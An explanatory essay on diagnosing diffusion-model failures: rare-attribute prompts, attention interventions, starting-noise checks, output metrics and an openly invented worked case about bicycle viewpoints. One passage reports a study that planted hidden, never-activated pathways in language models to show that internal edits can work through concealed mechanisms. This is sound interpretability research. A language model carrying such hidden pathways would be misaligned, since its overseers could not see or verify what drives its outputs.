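The measurement that best predicts a failure may be of little help in repairing it. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Where to Look Is Not How to Fix*, studied unusual requests such as a blue pizza. They wrote 216 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair had the same object and setting, but one had a common attribute and the other a rare one. They then computed an index of how poorly the parts of a prompt predict the encoding of the whole, mainly using the output of the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers for the denoiser.

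Among the rare prompts, the index had a rank correlation of 0.68 with how often images got the attribute wrong. A randomly chosen failure had a higher index than a randomly chosen success 89 per cent of the time.

To fix the problem, Wu and Summa trained a small add-on that made the encodings of rare prompts more like those of common ones. On six test prompts, the share of the object's pixels with the requested colour fell by 6.8 percentage points. Changing how the denoiser attends to the prompt raised that share by 2.7 points.

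Wu and Summa found the same mismatch inside the denoiser. They measured how much of the attention to the attribute fell on the object. In two versions of Stable Diffusion, common prompts had the largest advantage over rare ones on this measure at a block in the first half of the network, but strengthening attention to the attribute worked best at a block in the second half.

| Model | Change in colour match, first-half block | Change in colour match, second-half block |
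|---|---|---|
| SDXL | −0.1 points | +0.6 points |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | +0.2 points | +0.8 points |

These effects are weak. Neither gain in the second half remains significant after correction for the number of blocks tested, and the difference between the two blocks is clear only for SDXL. Prompts with a higher index did not consistently benefit more from the repair. The correlation between index and benefit was −0.17 for SDXL and a non-significant +0.11 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. A developer could use the index to identify risky prompts, but not to predict which ones this repair would help.

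### Pushes that create unnatural states

Wu and Summa also flattened all attention to the prompt at the second-half block of SDXL, which lowered the colour match by 13 points. This shows that the model needs the block, but the block may not be faulty, since removing a working part also causes damage.

Large interventions can put a network into states it never reaches by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention produce such states. Some are harmless, but others trigger behaviour that normally never occurs.

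Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured the problem by adding hidden pathways to four language models. No test prompt activated these pathways, so the models' answers stayed the same. They then edited the models' internal states about 1.4 million times, trying to switch an answer, for example from "he" to "she", and turned the pathways off to see which edits depended on them. For three of the four kinds of pathway, when an automatic search chose the edits, 81 to 100 per cent of the successful ones on the he-or-she task worked mainly through the hidden pathways.

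Two common measures of distance from the model's normal states did worse than guessing at identifying these edits. A test that held later parts of the network to their normal range did much better, but it was unreliable when the planted pathway kept every neuron within its usual range. The problem may be rare in some models, since at most 0.8 per cent of successful edits in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models relied on unusual activity in individual neurons, but in one test on an unmodified Qwen model about 30 per cent did.

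Zhou's image networks were accurate in ordinary runs but unstable when started far from normal states, and there is a similar danger with diffusion models. One easy check is the length of the starting noise, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values. For 3,072 random values with a standard deviation of 1, the length averages about 55.4, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Noise that is 8 per cent longer is about six standard deviations above that average, far outside the range the model normally starts from.

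In *It's Never Too Late*, Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026) keep the network and prompt fixed and search for starting noises that make a model's images more varied, penalising noises of unlikely length. With SDXL-Turbo, the variety of four images, on a scale from 1 to 4, rose from 2.0 to 4.0 with no loss of rated quality. The model could therefore already produce these images. But noise of a normal length can still have an unusual pattern, so the result doesn't show that random noise would often produce them.

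### Relying on one feature

A probe may have a real effect that the chosen measurement misses, so an unchanged score does not show that the probe did nothing. In one experiment by Jin and colleagues, raising the guidance strength from 3 to 7 barely changed the match between image and prompt (0.320 and 0.319 on a CLIP-based metric), but ImageReward's quality rating fell from 0.89 to 0.55 and colour saturation rose from 0.28 to 0.51.

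The measurement can also improve for the wrong reason. In a further test on 220 prompts, Wu and Summa found that the match to the requested colour improved by 0.155 inside the object and 0.157 in the background, so the edit may have tinted the whole picture instead of colouring the object.

### A worked diagnosis

The following case and its numbers are invented. A diffusion model generates photographs of vehicles in 32 steps at a guidance strength of 4. For bicycles, its precision is 0.81 and its recall is 0.34. The corresponding figures for two sets of real photographs are 0.74 and 0.71. The generated images look good, but only 6 per cent show a bicycle from the front or back, compared with 30 per cent of the reference photographs.

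The developer suspects three causes: too few end-on photographs in the training data, too much guidance, and a denoiser error early in sampling, before the viewing angle is settled. In each test, they measure the share of end-on views in 5,000 images. The standard error is about 0.3 percentage points when the share is 6 per cent and 0.6 points when it is 21 per cent.

Before running anything, they write down how the share should respond if each fault were the only one.

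| Probe | Too few end-on photographs | Guidance too strong | Early denoiser error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn guidance off, same starting noise | Little change | Rises to about 30% | No clear prediction |
| Turn guidance off in the first quarter only | Little change | Rises to about 30% | No clear prediction |
| Count end-on views in the training data | Well below 30% | About 30% | About 30% |
| With guidance off, restart from noised real photographs after the first quarter | Same as a full run | Same as a full run | Higher than a full run |
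| Retrain with extra end-on photographs | Rises | Rises | Rises |

Retraining may well fix the model, but it comes last because it would be expected to help whichever suspected cause is the real one. Starting with the tests that need the least computation is also more efficient. *Early Failure Detection and Intervention in Video Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the same order when a video seems likely to fail. It first checks whether a single frame matches the prompt better than the whole video does, which would suggest a problem with the motion, and tries repairs that need more computation only if necessary.

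Turning guidance off raises the share of end-on views from 6 to 21 per cent. Of the 5,000 starting noises, 760 switch from a side view to an end-on view and only 10 switch the other way. Turning guidance off in only the first quarter of sampling raises the share to 20 per cent, and precision is still 0.79. Strong early guidance is therefore a cause of the missing views. Doubling the number of steps with guidance off leaves the share at 21 per cent, so step size isn't responsible for the remaining shortfall.

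The developer finds that 26 per cent of the training photographs are end-on. A perfect denoiser would reproduce that figure, so the training data can account for 4 of the remaining 9 points.

The developer takes bicycle photographs held back from training, 26 per cent of them end-on, adds noise to match the end of the first quarter of the run, and lets the model finish them without guidance. Of the resulting images, 26 per cent are end-on. When the photographs get the full starting noise instead, the share falls to 21 per cent, so the denoiser loses about 5 points in the first quarter. The second test also rules out a mismatch between the starting noise and the training noise, which the developer had not listed as a possible cause.

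The developer checks the restart probe on cars, for which the unguided model already produces the right mix of views. They plant a fault by shifting the denoiser's early estimates towards side views. The full run then produces too few end-on cars, while the restarted run does not. Without the fault, both runs produce the right share of end-on cars.

On the remaining evidence, the early error could come from too little training, a network that is too small, or captions that describe end-on bicycles badly. *FailureAtlas* (2025) found a similar ambiguity in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Many of the concepts the model drew badly were rare in its training data, but rarity didn't explain the others, which might reflect poor data, the training method or the network's design. The developer could test for too little training by training some copies for longer, and for bad captions by training others with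 corrected captions, using several random seeds for each.

The points also don't divide neatly between the faults, because the pull of early guidance depends on the mix in the data. In the theory of Jin and colleagues, guidance at strength 4 pulls towards four times the mean of the data. If side views sit at +1 and end-on views at −1, a 74/26 mix has a mean of 0.48, so guidance pulls towards 1.92. With a 70/30 mix the mean is 0.4 and the pull is towards 1.6. Adding end-on photographs would therefore probably also reduce the harm from guidance.

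### When output metrics are enough

A developer who only needs to choose which version of a model to release can often rely on output metrics, computed the same way for every version. If the versions come from separate training runs, Dufour and colleagues advise training several copies of each and treating an FID gap below about 2 per cent as inconclusive. The comparison should also use the guidance that users will get. When they tuned guidance separately for each set of images, 8 of their 25 networks moved at least five places in the ranking.

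Probes require more access than output metrics do. Anyone with enough samples and a reference set can compute FID, but a guidance sweep requires control of the sampler. Restarting a run requires its intermediate images, Harrington and colleagues' search requires derivatives through the whole sampler, and counting end-on bicycles requires the training data.

Probes can take little computation. With guidance on, each step normally takes two denoiser evaluations, so an ordinary FID from 50,000 images at 32 steps each takes 3.2 million. The bicycle probes and the planted test on cars take about 1.9 million in total, because they use only 5,000 images at a time and guidance is often off. Tuning takes much more computation. Dufour and colleagues needed about 14 FID values to find the best guidance strength for one set of images, or about 3,500 for their 250 sets. Retraining usually takes the most,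 and the bicycle developer would need several retrained models to learn why the early error occurs.
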